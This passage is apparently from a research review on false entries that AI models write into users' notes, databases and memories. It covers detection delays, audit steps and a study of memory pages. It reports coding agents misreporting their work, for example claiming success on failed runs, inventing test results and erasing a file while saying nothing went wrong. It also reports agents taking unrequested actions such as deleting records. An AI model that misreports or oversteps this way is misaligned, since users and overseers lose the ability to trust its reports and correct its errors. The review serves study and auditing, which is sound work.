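Without a prompt, the user mostly depends on what the assistant says it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a sample of 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the agents' work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

They also examined 339 such claims that agents had admitted to after a user challenged them, and 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. The user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

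Most of the unfaithful claims were probably less serious than that. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions in SWE-chat, the collection of conversations that Yang and colleagues used, and in 0.1% of sessions in another collection. These figures are compatible with the 37%, which counts any report with even one unsupported claim, however small.

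A report can also be accurate but leave out important information. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a test in which the same observer answered the same questions about the state of a task twice, once with the agent's full record and once with only the user's instructions and the agent's reports. Across 37 tasks, the share of information the observer could recover was 40.7 percentage points lower without the full record. One agent, for example, never mentioned a compatibility risk that was clear from its record.

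*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides the evidence closest to everyday apps. It compared agents' claims with the actual state of the database. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of the runs that had failed. In phone-company tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, the figure was 3%. But that lower figure comes from one set of tasks, which may also differ from the others in other ways. Most runs succeeded, so false claims of success made up about 6% of all 9,876 runs.

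Advani also analyzed AppWorld, a test that uses imitation email, calendar, shopping and notes apps. Agents claimed success in 76% of failed runs, and in 92% of failed runs involving the notes app. These figures are too high to use as a guide to current assistants, because the models date from the time of GPT-4o or earlier and Advani counted only runs from two of the four agent designs in which the agent declared an outcome.

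An assistant can write a false entry and still report its action truthfully. If it makes up an ingredient, such as cumin, and saves the recipe to Notion, no tool has failed, and its message "I've saved the recipe" is true.

### Approving without reading

If a prompt does appear, the user can compare the text with the request before the assistant saves it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users miss this chance through approval fatigue, when they see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. It reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026, the figure had risen to the 97% mentioned earlier. Users were more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval.

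Approval rates alone can't show whether people read the prompts, but Anthropic also tested this more directly. It paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published this to argue for replacing such prompts with its automated check. The testers had little reason to be careful, since none of their own work was at risk. That could explain the 13.6% but not the decline, because the stakes were equally low throughout. Part of the decline may have occurred because testers who approved everything quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

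In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people from outside the software industry, who are more like the users of a notes app. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. In one group, 34 people had to approve or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. They approved these unrequested actions 40% of the time (96 of 238 decisions). Thirty let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

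Some of those approvals were presumably deliberate, because a call to confirm a flight could be welcome. But participants averaged 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. That is enough time to consider whether to delete a timesheet, but not to check a page of notes against a conversation. Yan also described every action in plain language, and the action itself was the problem. A wrong number in a note the user requested is probably harder to catch.

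*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people who approve repeatedly may do so out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, and not necessarily out of trust.

Even a careful user may not be able to tell from an approval prompt what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, shows the prompt that OpenAI's Codex displayed when a user asked it to replace one word in a file. It contained a small program with an error check, the replacement and a search to verify the result. A shorter command can reveal even less. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` is approving code that the prompt doesn't show.

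App prompts can also fail to show what the assistant has removed. If the assistant edits a Notion page with `update_content`, a prompt that displays the full call lets the user compare the old passage with the new one. With `replace_content`, the call doesn't include the old text, so if the assistant has dropped the lemon juice from a recipe, the user has to remember that it was there.

The user may also not know which record the assistant is about to change. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. If a confirmation prompt showed only that job's number, few people would know whether it was theirs.

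### Opening the entry and recognizing the error

There don't seem to be published figures on how often people reopen their old notes. A message confirming that a note was saved gives the user one less reason to check it. Some entries are hidden from the start, like the notes Claude Code kept about the game developer, who had never read any of them.

When people do open an entry, they can mistake unfamiliar content for their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each one, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones and had to say which they remembered working on.

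Participants claimed to remember about a quarter of the new sentences. The share rose to 39% for new sentences about a problem they had worked on, even though Zindulka and colleagues had deliberately made those sentences distinctive. One of them proposed collecting microplastics with genetically modified "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp". A wrong cooking time of 25 minutes in a user's own recipe is much less conspicuous.

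The participants hadn't chosen the topics and had to produce 40 sentences in one sitting, so they probably remembered less than the user would about an aunt's soup. But they were tested after only a week, and a user may not reopen the recipe for a year.

People who notice that something is wrong may still not suspect the assistant. When a chatbot had supplied an idea and study participants had written the sentence about it alone, they correctly identified the source of the idea only 38% of the time. This is worse than guessing and means they usually took the idea for their own. They were right 92% of the time when they had done everything themselves and 79% when the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence. They also overestimated their accuracy about the sources of ideas by 12 percentage points.

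Zindulka and colleagues found that work done partly by a person and partly by an AI was the hardest to attribute, and most notes that people write with an assistant are mixed in this way. However, none of the study's conditions quite matches the case of an assistant adding two details to a user's recipe.

### A simple model of the delay

A rough calculation shows how quickly these difficulties add up to months. Let *a* be the probability that the user opens an entry in a given month, and *r* the probability that they then recognize the error. The chance of discovery in that month is

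*q* = *a* × *r*

If an error has the same probability *q* of being noticed each month, independent of the other months, the probability that it is still unnoticed after *n* months is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The mean delay is 1/*q* months, and the median is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *q*).

For an old note, suppose the user has a 5% chance of opening it each month and recognizes the error half the time. Then *q* is 2.5%, the mean delay is 40 months, and the median is about 27. The mean is higher because a minority of errors last for many years. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them, so it helps to vary them:

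| Entry | Opened each month | Error recognized | Found each month | Mean delay (months) | Median delay (months) | Unnoticed after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment in a work calendar | 95% | 80% | 76% | 1.3 | Under 1 | Almost none |
| Note for a current project | 50% | 50% | 25% | 4 | 2.4 | 18% |
| Old note, obvious error | 5% | 100% | 5% | 20 | 14 | 74% |
| Old note, ordinary error | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 40 | 27 | 86% |
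| Old note, subtle error | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 200 | 138 | 97% |

Even if the user recognized every error on sight, half of the errors in old notes would last more than a year. A careful user can therefore miss an error for months because they rarely need the note it is in.

The model probably overestimates how many errors users find in old notes, because it assumes a new 50% chance of recognizing an error each time the user opens the note. A person who accepted "25 minutes" in March will probably accept it again in September. If the user instead recognized half of all errors the first time they opened the notes and never recognized the other half, they would have found about 37% of the errors after 27 months, compared with about 50% in the model.

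Users also become less likely to recognize an error as their memory fades. If the chance of recognizing one starts at 50% but halves every six months, the user will eventually find only about 21% of the errors in old notes. The rest are never found, so they have no detection delay to measure.

The model leaves out two ways that bad entries can be noticed sooner. A user who suspects one entry may check many others on the same day, and a wrong entry can cause a visible problem.

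### Why published reports show short delays

The largest collection of cases seems to contradict this. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 were GitHub issues, and the others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws.

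Of the 290 reports, they classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Their figures on consequences cover the 207 incidents and demonstrations. They analyzed 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290. They compared the agent's labels with their own for those 100 and reviewed its output.

In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately afterward stated that no problems had occurred. In 21% of cases the agent recognized the harm and apologized, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as by inventing test results. So in about four out of five of these cases, the user couldn't have learned of the damage from the agent.

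Users noticed immediately anyway in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known. In 10% they noticed later, and in 8% they remained unaware. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

These percentages can't give the true rate of unnoticed damage, because the collection includes only cases that somebody discovered. Users who never find an error don't open a GitHub issue about it. The 8% of cases in which users were unaware are in the data because security researchers reported them, and they typically involve an attacker silently stealing passwords or keys. Without those researchers, that share would have been close to zero, however many users had undiscovered errors in their files.

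The kind of damage also affects how soon people notice it. Deletions made up 39% of the cases and leaked secrets 17%. The other 44% involved writing, such as replacing real content with generated data, and only these resemble false entries. An empty drive is hard to overlook. Programmers also run their code, often within minutes, and a damaged file can stop it from working, whereas the wrong amount of cumin in a recipe doesn't cause an error. Zhong and colleagues studied only files on users' own computers, and they point out that agents also change databases, web applications and cloud services.

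Studies that rely on users' reports can also miss failures that users overlook or forget. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user hadn't expected, and found 4,367 posts describing at least one. They warn that people tend to post about unusual or frustrating failures, so subtle ones may be missing. They also showed 73 experienced users descriptions of such failures, because people often didn't remember their own without prompting. The participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice.

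People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than did people who hadn't. Experience may make people more alert, but people who are more alert could also be more likely to report a failure, because they know they have experienced one only if they noticed it.

Finally, measured delays are too short while the entries that take longest to find remain undiscovered. Suppose an assistant put 1,000 false entries into old notes 18 months ago, and each had the 2.5% monthly chance of discovery from the simple model. Users would have found about 366 of them by now, after an average of just under nine months. That average is less than a quarter of the true mean of 40 months, even if users reported every discovery.

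## What happens when a false entry is used later

When the salesperson added Priya Nair to the customer database, the assistant guessed "Manufacturing" as her industry. Suppose she actually works for a group of hospitals. In April the salesperson asks for help preparing for a call with her. The assistant retrieves her row, writes a briefing that suggests talking about factory downtime, and saves it in a notes app.

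In September the salesperson asks the assistant which customers to invite to a factory-safety event that costs the company 400 euros per guest. The assistant searches both apps, finds the row and the briefing, and recommends Nair. It adds that two records confirm her industry, and the salesperson pays for her place.

Each step after the guess was reasonable, given what the assistant could see. But nothing in the row marked "Manufacturing" as a guess, so both the assistant and the salesperson treated it as the salesperson's own entry.

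### Losing the source

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related failure called authority collapse, in which an assistant condenses a conversation into a memory that keeps a claim but drops its source. "The user lives in Seattle" reads the same whether the user said it or someone else reported it and the user never confirmed it. Even if the claim is true, only the user's own statement would justify changing their profile.

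Zhan and colleagues tested this with 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but the user made it in only one. In the other, it came from another source, such as a third party's report or a suggestion by the assistant. The researchers combined seven sets of instructions for writing memories with seven language models, and the failure occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The other combination avoided it by storing none of the claims that the user hadn't made.

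On average, the models left out 74% of the claims that the user hadn't made. They stored about 18% as if the user had authorized them, and only 8% with enough information about the source to prevent that mistake. When a model stored such a claim, it failed to include enough information about the source about two times out of three.

Zhan and colleagues then gave the models memories without sources and asked them to do tasks that depended on them. The models carried out the action in 50.3% of cases where the original source didn't permit it and in 49.4% of cases where it did. The entries looked the same in both cases, so the models could hardly have told them apart. When the memory's text included its source, the models still carried out the action in 40.5% of cases where the source didn't permit it.

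In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, one model took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases (17%). This rate is lower than 50% mainly because the model often hadn't stored the claim. It probably better reflects the full chain of events, but the conversations were constructed for the test, and the rate in consumer apps could be quite different.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the general problem as an agent assuming its memory is accurate without checking it. An agent can follow a faulty memory even after working out the right answer. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. A new arithmetic problem mentioned Tuesday but explicitly ruled out doubling. The agent calculated the correct total, 61, but still answered 122.

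### The feedback loop

When the assistant saved the briefing, it created a second false entry. In this feedback loop, an assistant reads its own entry, uses it in new text, and saves that text as another entry, which it may read later.

The second record about Nair adds no evidence, though the two seem to support each other. If one guess in ten is wrong, two independent guesses will both be wrong 1% of the time. If the assistant copied the second from the first, both will be wrong 10% of the time, and further copies won't lower that figure.

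The salesperson can also repeat the false entry. After reading the briefing, they might write, "Nair is in manufacturing, so send her the new brochure." The assistant can then use the salesperson's own words as a source for a new entry, and anyone who checks that entry against the message will find that the two match.

Some memory systems reuse their own earlier entries by design. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized language models affect people over time, prints the instructions it used to summarize participants' conversations. From the second session on, the model received its previous summary and the latest conversation, and had to "incorporate and integrate" the older information. The prompt didn't include the earlier conversations, so the model couldn't check an old claim against what the participant had said. The instructions also favored detailed entries, such as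 "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" over "likes fondue". If the model invented the childhood memories in the first session, the instructions for the second would encourage it to keep them.

*KEEPER* (2026), which studies memories that a model repeatedly rewrites, calls the survival of a wrong claim through such rewriting self-consistency bias.

A false entry can also come back after someone deletes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studied agents that save general rules from their past work. An agent that follows a wrong rule leaves records of wrong actions. When it later looks for lessons in those records, it may write the same rule again, even if the old one is gone. In the Nair example, correcting the row would leave the briefing in place, and the assistant could use the briefing to restore the error.

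Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier rules and later ones that are consistent with this loop, but they don't claim that errors inevitably grow. They also compared agents that stored only records of past tasks with agents that stored only rules and summaries drawn from those records. Across three kinds of task and three models, the agents with records succeeded more often in seven of nine comparisons, by up to 12 percentage points, and trailed by about a point or less in the other two. Reproduced errors could explain part of that gap, but so could useful details that the summaries left out.

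### Following one planted error

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how long an error lasts in an assistant's memory. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, on topics such as a user's preferences, plans and routines. At the third turn, they inserted either a correct assistant reply or the same reply with one false statement, then followed the effects for 12 more turns. Another model played the user, so a false reply could also influence the user's next question.

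This let them separate two routes the error could take. In one version, the error entered only the assistant's memory. In another, it affected only the simulated user's next question, as when the salesperson repeats "Nair is in manufacturing". Other versions used both routes or neither.

When the false statement could spread through both the memory and the user's questions, it affected 58% of the next replies from one model and 64% from the other, compared with conversations that had no planted error. After 12 turns, these figures had fallen to 4% and 7%. The error lasted longer in the memory, and a direct question could bring it back after it had disappeared from ordinary replies, so a user might wrongly conclude that the assistant had forgotten it. Most of this lasting effect came through the memory rather than the user's questions.

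The error gradually faded when the assistant kept rewriting one combined memory, but it stayed when the assistant saved each exchange as a separate entry. Notes and database rows are more like the separate entries, because they usually don't change until someone edits them.

Xiao and colleagues also tried repairing the damage three turns after the error. Restoring only the memory reduced the remaining effect by 70%, restoring only the conversation reduced it by 28%, and restoring both reduced it by 98%. So a user who corrects a false entry may see the error again in the same chat, because the assistant can still read it in the conversation.

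These experiments used small models with seven billion parameters, which are much weaker than current commercial assistants. Xiao and colleagues also kept only cases in which the error had reached the memory, so the results show what happens after a bad write but not how often one occurs. Twelve turns is also a short time compared with the months a note can stay in an app.

### Checking an entry from memory

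A user who comes across a doubtful entry may try to remember what really happened. Unfortunately, reading the entry can change what they remember.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later had them read an AI-generated summary of it. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the design in detail. The animated clip lasted 25 seconds and showed the car approaching either a stop sign or a yield sign. The summary, which participants read 24 to 48 hours later, named either the right sign or the wrong one. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. 331 people completed both sessions, and 328 remained after attention checks.

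Of the people who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one, which is slightly worse than guessing. Almost all participants (96.6%) correctly answered whether the video took place by day or at night, so they hadn't forgotten all of it.

The drop from 84% to 45% probably overstates the harm a wrong summary does compared with no summary, because the accurate summary may have reminded people of the right sign. If we assume, as a rough model, that some participants followed whatever summary they had read and the rest ignored it, then about 39% followed it. People without a summary would have been right about 73% of the time, so the drop caused by a wrong summary would still be large, from 73% to 45%.

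According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), misleading summaries distorted people's memory just as much when the researchers attributed them to an AI as when they attributed them to a human. People who trusted AI less or were less familiar with it were no better protected. A label such as "written by AI" may still help users identify which entries to check, but it probably won't protect their memory while they read them.

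An earlier experiment suggests that people also see the false entry at a bad time. SmarterArticles describes a 1978 study in which the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a similar accident. Misleading information did more damage just before the memory test than right after the slides. Someone who opens an old note and immediately checks it against memory is in much the same position as the people misled just before the test.

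So if "25 minutes" feels familiar when the user rereads the soup recipe, that is weak evidence that the aunt said it. Trying to recall the cooking time before opening the page is a better check, and looking at the original message, which contains no cooking time, is better still.

The experiment didn't test people's own notes, and a person may remember an aunt's recipe better than a road sign in a short animation. It also didn't test delays of months, after which people's weaker memories might be easier to distort. The two-choice test can't fully separate people whose memory changed from people who had forgotten the sign and trusted the summary, though both groups would approve a false entry.

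The researchers had also edited the misleading summaries to name the wrong sign, so the experiment doesn't show how mistakes that an AI makes by itself affect memory. To examine such mistakes, they separately had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the two clips. All 20 contained errors, 12 added things that weren't in the video, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. These results come from two clips and one prompt, and they may not apply to text notes, which don't require a model to interpret video.

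### Errors in AI-written medical notes

Some of the best-documented false entries that could do serious harm are in medical notes. Many doctors now use an AI scribe, a program that records a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's file. Other doctors may later rely on that note without having heard the consultation.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province chose its approved scribes. The purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, had given every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then checked the resulting notes for accuracy and completeness. All 20 systems that Supply Ontario went on to approve had made errors:

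| Error | Approved systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 of 20 | A referral for therapy, blood tests, "no masses found" |
| Wrong drug | 12 of 20 | A different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed |
| Missing mental health details | 17 of 20 | Key details missing from at least one of the two notes |

Six of the 17 systems had problems with the mental health details in both notes.

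"No masses found" may be the most worrying example, because nobody in the recording discussed masses. Another doctor could read the phrase as an examination result and decide not to repeat the examination. An invented blood test is less dangerous, since the patient or the laboratory might ask about it.

Nine systems invented content, and each wrote two notes, so between nine and 18 of the 40 notes (23% to 45%) contained invented content. Two recordings are too few to give a reliable error rate for real consultations. The true rate might be lower if the recordings were unusually difficult, or higher because the vendors produced their notes without supervision. They had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result.

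Accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points in the evaluation, and a bidder could score zero on it and still win approval. The tests were done before the approved list took effect in April 2025, so current scribes may well be better.

The scribes are only partly an example of unnoticed false entries, because the doctor knows that the software is writing a note and is meant to review it. OntarioMD, which supports doctors' use of technology, issued guidelines telling them to review the notes, but the approved systems didn't have to make doctors confirm that they had. If a doctor skips the review or misses the wrong drug, the false entry goes unnoticed. The Auditor General of Ontario warns that such errors could lead to harmful treatment but doesn't report any patient harmed by one, and the recordings in the test involved no real patients.

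### Clutter and serious harm

Most false entries probably do little or no damage. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested whether memories about a user affected which news outlets AI agents cited. An irrelevant memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect on any of five measures across six models, though the test could have missed changes of a few percentage points. Memories that the user was a Republican, preferred certain outlets or distrusted the media did change the citations. A false memory about a houseplant may therefore be harmless, but one about the user's politics could affect the news they see without their knowing why.

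The following examples are illustrative:

| What is affected | False entry | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing important | Two teaspoons of cumin instead of one | The soup tastes different |
| Money | A fictional restaurant in an expense system | The company pays for a meal that nobody ate |
| Health | The wrong drug in a medical note | Another doctor prescribes it again |
| Legal duties | A notice period of one month instead of three | The user gives notice too late and owes more rent |
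| Other people | A new address in the wrong Anna Berg's record | Her letters go to someone else |

Mistakes about other people are particularly hard to correct, because those people usually can't see the entry. Nair would know that she doesn't work in manufacturing, but she has no access to the database. She might discover the mistake when the invitation arrives, or she might ignore the invitation.

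Automatic sharing makes correction harder still. The Auditor General of Ontario describes a privacy breach in September 2024, when an unapproved AI transcription tool recorded patient information discussed at a hospital meeting and sent the notes to current and former staff. If the notes contained an error, correcting the hospital's copy would not have corrected the copies staff had received.

The harm also depends on how someone uses an entry, which can change long after the assistant wrote it. If an assistant adds "nut-free" to a cake recipe without any basis, the label poses no danger until the user bakes the cake for a child with a nut allergy.

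## How to audit a store for AI-written errors

A user who finds the invented cumin in the soup recipe still has forty other recipes that the assistant saved, and perhaps calendar entries and memories too. To find out which are wrong, the user has to audit the store by comparing its contents with what they asked for and what the assistant did.

The evidence for this comparison doesn't last long. Notion's free plan lets users see a page's earlier versions from only the past seven days, according to GoodDollar's *Delete & restore content*, a copy of Notion's help page. The limit is 30 days on the Plus plan and 90 on the Business plan, and the Enterprise plan has no limit. Google Workspace, Google's office suite for organizations, keeps most logs for six months, and administrators can't extend that, according to Google's *Data retention and lag times*.

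Under the simple model of detection delay, about 93% of ordinary errors in old notes would go undetected for longer than Notion's 90-day retention period, and 86% for longer than Google's six-month period. Many audits will therefore lack some of the best evidence.

### The steps

| Step | One person | An organization also |
|---|---|---|
| Pause writing | Disconnects the assistant or blocks its write tools, and stops it from saving memories | Revokes every member's connection and stops scheduled agents |
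| Copy | Exports the app's contents and the assistant's conversations | Exports the logs before they expire |
| List connectors | Notes which assistants had access, and from when to when | Includes connections that members have since removed |
| Find AI writes | Looks at entries and page versions from those dates | Uses author fields and logs |
| Match | Searches the conversations for each request | Compares requests, logged tool calls and entries |
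| Check content | Compares every name, number and date with the conversation | Runs automatic screens, checks all high-risk entries and samples the rest |
| Repair | Corrects the entry from the original source | Keeps a list of every change and the reason for it |
| Trace copies | Searches other apps and the assistant's memories for the same error | Tells anyone outside who received a copy |

Pausing the assistant comes first because otherwise it may put an error back while the user is correcting it. The user should also copy everything before correcting anything, because each correction changes the app's record of who last edited that entry and when.

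The user with the soup can compare all forty recipes with the old conversations in less than an hour and a half, at two minutes per recipe. Logs, screens and samples become worthwhile when a store has thousands of entries.

### Which assistants had access

Notion workspace owners can see and manage connected AI programs under Settings, in the "Manage workspace clients" part of the Notion MCP page, according to Notion's *Security best practices*. Larger customers can also get the list through an API. Notion's *List MCP client connections in an organization* says each result names a member and an AI program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and gives the earliest connection time and the most recent activity.

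These two dates can rule out a connection as the source of an entry. If a member first connected Claude on March 3, a page from January can't have come through that connection. The page could still have come through another connection, and the list leaves out internal connections that belong to the workspace as a whole. An unrecognized program can also supply its own name, so the name alone doesn't prove which assistant connected.

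An auditor can use Notion's audit log to find connections that a member has removed. Notion's *Audit log events* lists separate events for connecting and disconnecting an outside integration. Google's *OAuth log events* describes the Google Workspace equivalent, which records each time someone authorizes an outside app to access contacts, calendars or Drive files. That log goes back only six months, so an assistant that someone authorized in January may still be writing entries in December, after the authorization has dropped out of the log.

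### Author fields, page versions and logs

Notion's two author fields, `created_by` and `last_edited_by`, won't identify every AI write. Notion provides them for pages, databases and the blocks of text within pages, but changes made through its official connector appear as the user's own, according to *Notion MCP Tools Now Use Official Notion Server*, an announcement from Dust, a platform for building AI agents. Edits made through Dust's older Notion tools, which some customers still have, appear under the integration's name. One workspace can therefore contain both kinds of edit, and a search for the integration would find only the second. The `last_edited_by` field also holds only one name, so if the assistant rewrites a page and the user then fixes a comma, the field shows the user.

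Page versions are more useful because they show what changed. Notion saves a version every ten minutes while someone is editing and again two minutes after the last edit, according to GoodDollar's copy of the help page. If the assistant changes a page while the user is typing on it, one version may contain both sets of changes, and the user has to work out which were whose.

Notion's Enterprise customers also have an audit log that goes back 365 days. Notion's *Audit log* explains that owners can filter it by the person, integration or agent that performed an action, and that it covers page edits by outside AI tools. For Notion's own Custom Agents, the log attributes each page edit to the agent and also includes the person who started the run. It has some gaps:

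- It starts only when the customer upgrades to Enterprise, so earlier events are missing for good.
- The live feed that companies can send to their security software doesn't include the text of the pages.
- An export contains only events that match the current filters, and it stops two hours before the time of export. An auditor who forgets to clear a filter may conclude that the assistant wrote nothing.

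It isn't clear from this description whether an edit made through ChatGPT appears under ChatGPT's name or the user's. An organization can find out by having the assistant create one page in an empty test workspace and checking the author field, the page history and the log. The same test works for any app, including poorly documented ones.

Google has several logs, each with part of the information an audit needs. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* covers what users do with Gemini in Google's office apps. It includes the action, the app, the time and the user's email address, which is listed as the actor. According to Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events*, this log began on June 20, 2025, and keeps up to 180 days of data. It has no field for the text that Gemini wrote. One of the listed actions is `add_to_calendar`, but Calendar isn't among the listed apps, so someone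 who filters by app could miss calendar events that Gemini added. Any action in the separate Gemini app gets the same label, `classic_use_case_gemini`, so it may be impossible to tell a saved event from an ordinary chat.

Google Calendar's log records how each request arrived, with one value for Android devices and another for Google's programming interface, according to an older copy of Google's developer documentation. A request through the programming interface came from a program, though not necessarily an AI assistant. GRCC's *How to Verify the Creation Date of Google Calendar Events*, a college support page, describes how an administrator can find out when someone created an event by filtering the log by user and calendar. If a company copies its Google logs into Microsoft's security software, the data can also include the application's name and whether it was impersonating a user,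 according to Microsoft.

The Drive log records which files Gemini read. Google (2024) announced that the log would include an "item content accessed" event for every file that Gemini opens to answer a query. If Gemini fills a spreadsheet with the amounts for twelve receipts but the log shows that it opened only eleven, the twelfth amount probably has no source, though Google warns that in rare cases it doesn't report an event.

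Microsoft 365 is unusually good for finding the original requests. If an organization has auditing on, Microsoft automatically logs use of its Copilot assistant. According to Microsoft's description of the log, the records include who used Copilot, when and where, and which files it accessed. Administrators with the right tools can also view the prompts and responses, according to Microsoft's data protection guide. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Launches the Copilot Interaction Export API* (2025) describes a way to export those conversations in bulk, but only an authorized app can use it, and it was slow at launch. Microsoft keeps audit logs for other companies' AI apps, such as ChatGPT, for 180 days, but it charges separately for them, and an organization may not have paid.

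Other companies differ in how their logs identify who acted. Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, for developers who connect agents to its customer databases, states that audit trails attribute every action to the user who authorized the connection. The database company MongoDB also attributes an assistant's actions to the user, but its organization log includes a separate ID for the AI program. An auditor can filter by that ID, but in Salesforce it might be hard to tell the assistant's guess about Nair's industry from what the salesperson typed.

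Google's and Microsoft's logs are for administrators. Someone with a personal account, or on one of Notion's cheaper plans, mostly has to rely on page versions, creation dates and old conversations.

### Comparing requests, tool calls and entries

An organization with good records can make three lists: the requests in its conversations, the tool calls in its logs, and the entries in the store. Some logs can serve as the list of tool calls with little extra work. Atlassian's *MCP tool invocations now in audit logs* announces that the company, which makes project management software, now logs each use of a tool through its connector.

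The auditor then matches the items by time, by page or record ID, and by wording. For the soup, there might be a request at 18:02, a call to create a page at 18:03, and a page with the same creation time. Many logs use universal time instead of local time, so a request late on Monday evening in New York can have a Tuesday timestamp.

An item can be missing from one or two of the lists:

| Request | Tool call | Entry | Likely meaning |
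|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A normal write, though its content can still be wrong |
| Yes | No | Yes | The user typed the entry, or the assistant wrote it by a route that the log doesn't cover |
| Yes | Yes | No | The call failed, the entry went to the wrong place, or someone deleted it |
| Yes | No | No | A claimed write, or a request that the assistant declined |
| No | Yes | Yes | A write that nobody requested, or one whose conversation the user has deleted |
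| No | Yes | No | An unrequested write that failed or that someone has since removed |
| No | No | Yes | Usually the user's own entry, a colleague's, or an import |

The entries to check first are those with a tool call but no request. A user without logs has only two of the lists, so they can't tell an unrequested write from something they typed and forgot. The iPhone user with the blank calendar event had this problem.

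A match in all three lists shows only that the assistant did the kind of thing the user asked for. The auditor still has to find each name, number and date from the entry in the conversation or in a source that the assistant read. In the soup recipe, this check exposes the two teaspoons and the 25 minutes. The auditor should also look through the conversation for details missing from the entry, because checking only what the entry contains won't reveal that the assistant dropped the lemon juice.

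This won't catch an update to the wrong record, as with the two Anna Bergs. The auditor also has to confirm that the assistant changed the right record, for example by checking it against an employer or phone number the user mentioned in the same conversation.

### Tracing a ChatGPT memory to its source

ChatGPT's export files allow this kind of matching for memories. They contain each conversation with message IDs, creation times and the model that replied. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues obtained their files under Article 15 of the GDPR, the European privacy law that gives people a right to a copy of their data.

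ChatGPT saved memories with an internal tool called `bio`. To find them, Dash and colleagues searched the files for messages from `bio` with the text "model set context updated", which confirms a save. Each confirmation has a `parent` field that points to the message ChatGPT sent to the tool, which contains the memory. The researchers treated the user's message immediately before that one as the trigger. For "User likes Nirvana", the trigger was a request for similar bands. They connected all 2,050 memories in their collection to messages in 1,058 conversations this way.

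A user can do the same for a doubtful memory by opening the export in a text editor and searching for the memory's wording. The message just before a memory isn't always its source, because the information may come from a file or from something the user said earlier, as with the name in the cover letter. The method works better for ChatGPT's older memory system, because the newer one can combine many conversations into one memory, which may then have no single trigger.

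### Memories missing from the memory page

An audit that starts from the assistant's memory page will miss whatever the page leaves out. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) measured how much the page omits for free accounts on five assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, choosing rare but plausible values that an assistant was unlikely to guess. They then mentioned the details in ordinary conversations without asking the assistant to remember anything.

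Next they deleted the chat history, kept the saved memories, and looked for the details in three places: the memory page, the answer to a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and the answers to a separate question about each detail. The results, as a percentage of the details, were:

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40 | 31 | 71 |
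| Gemini | 0 | 17 | 30 |
| Copilot | 0 | 18 | 35 |
| Claude | 25 | 6 | 25 |
| Replika | 39 | 42 | 48 |

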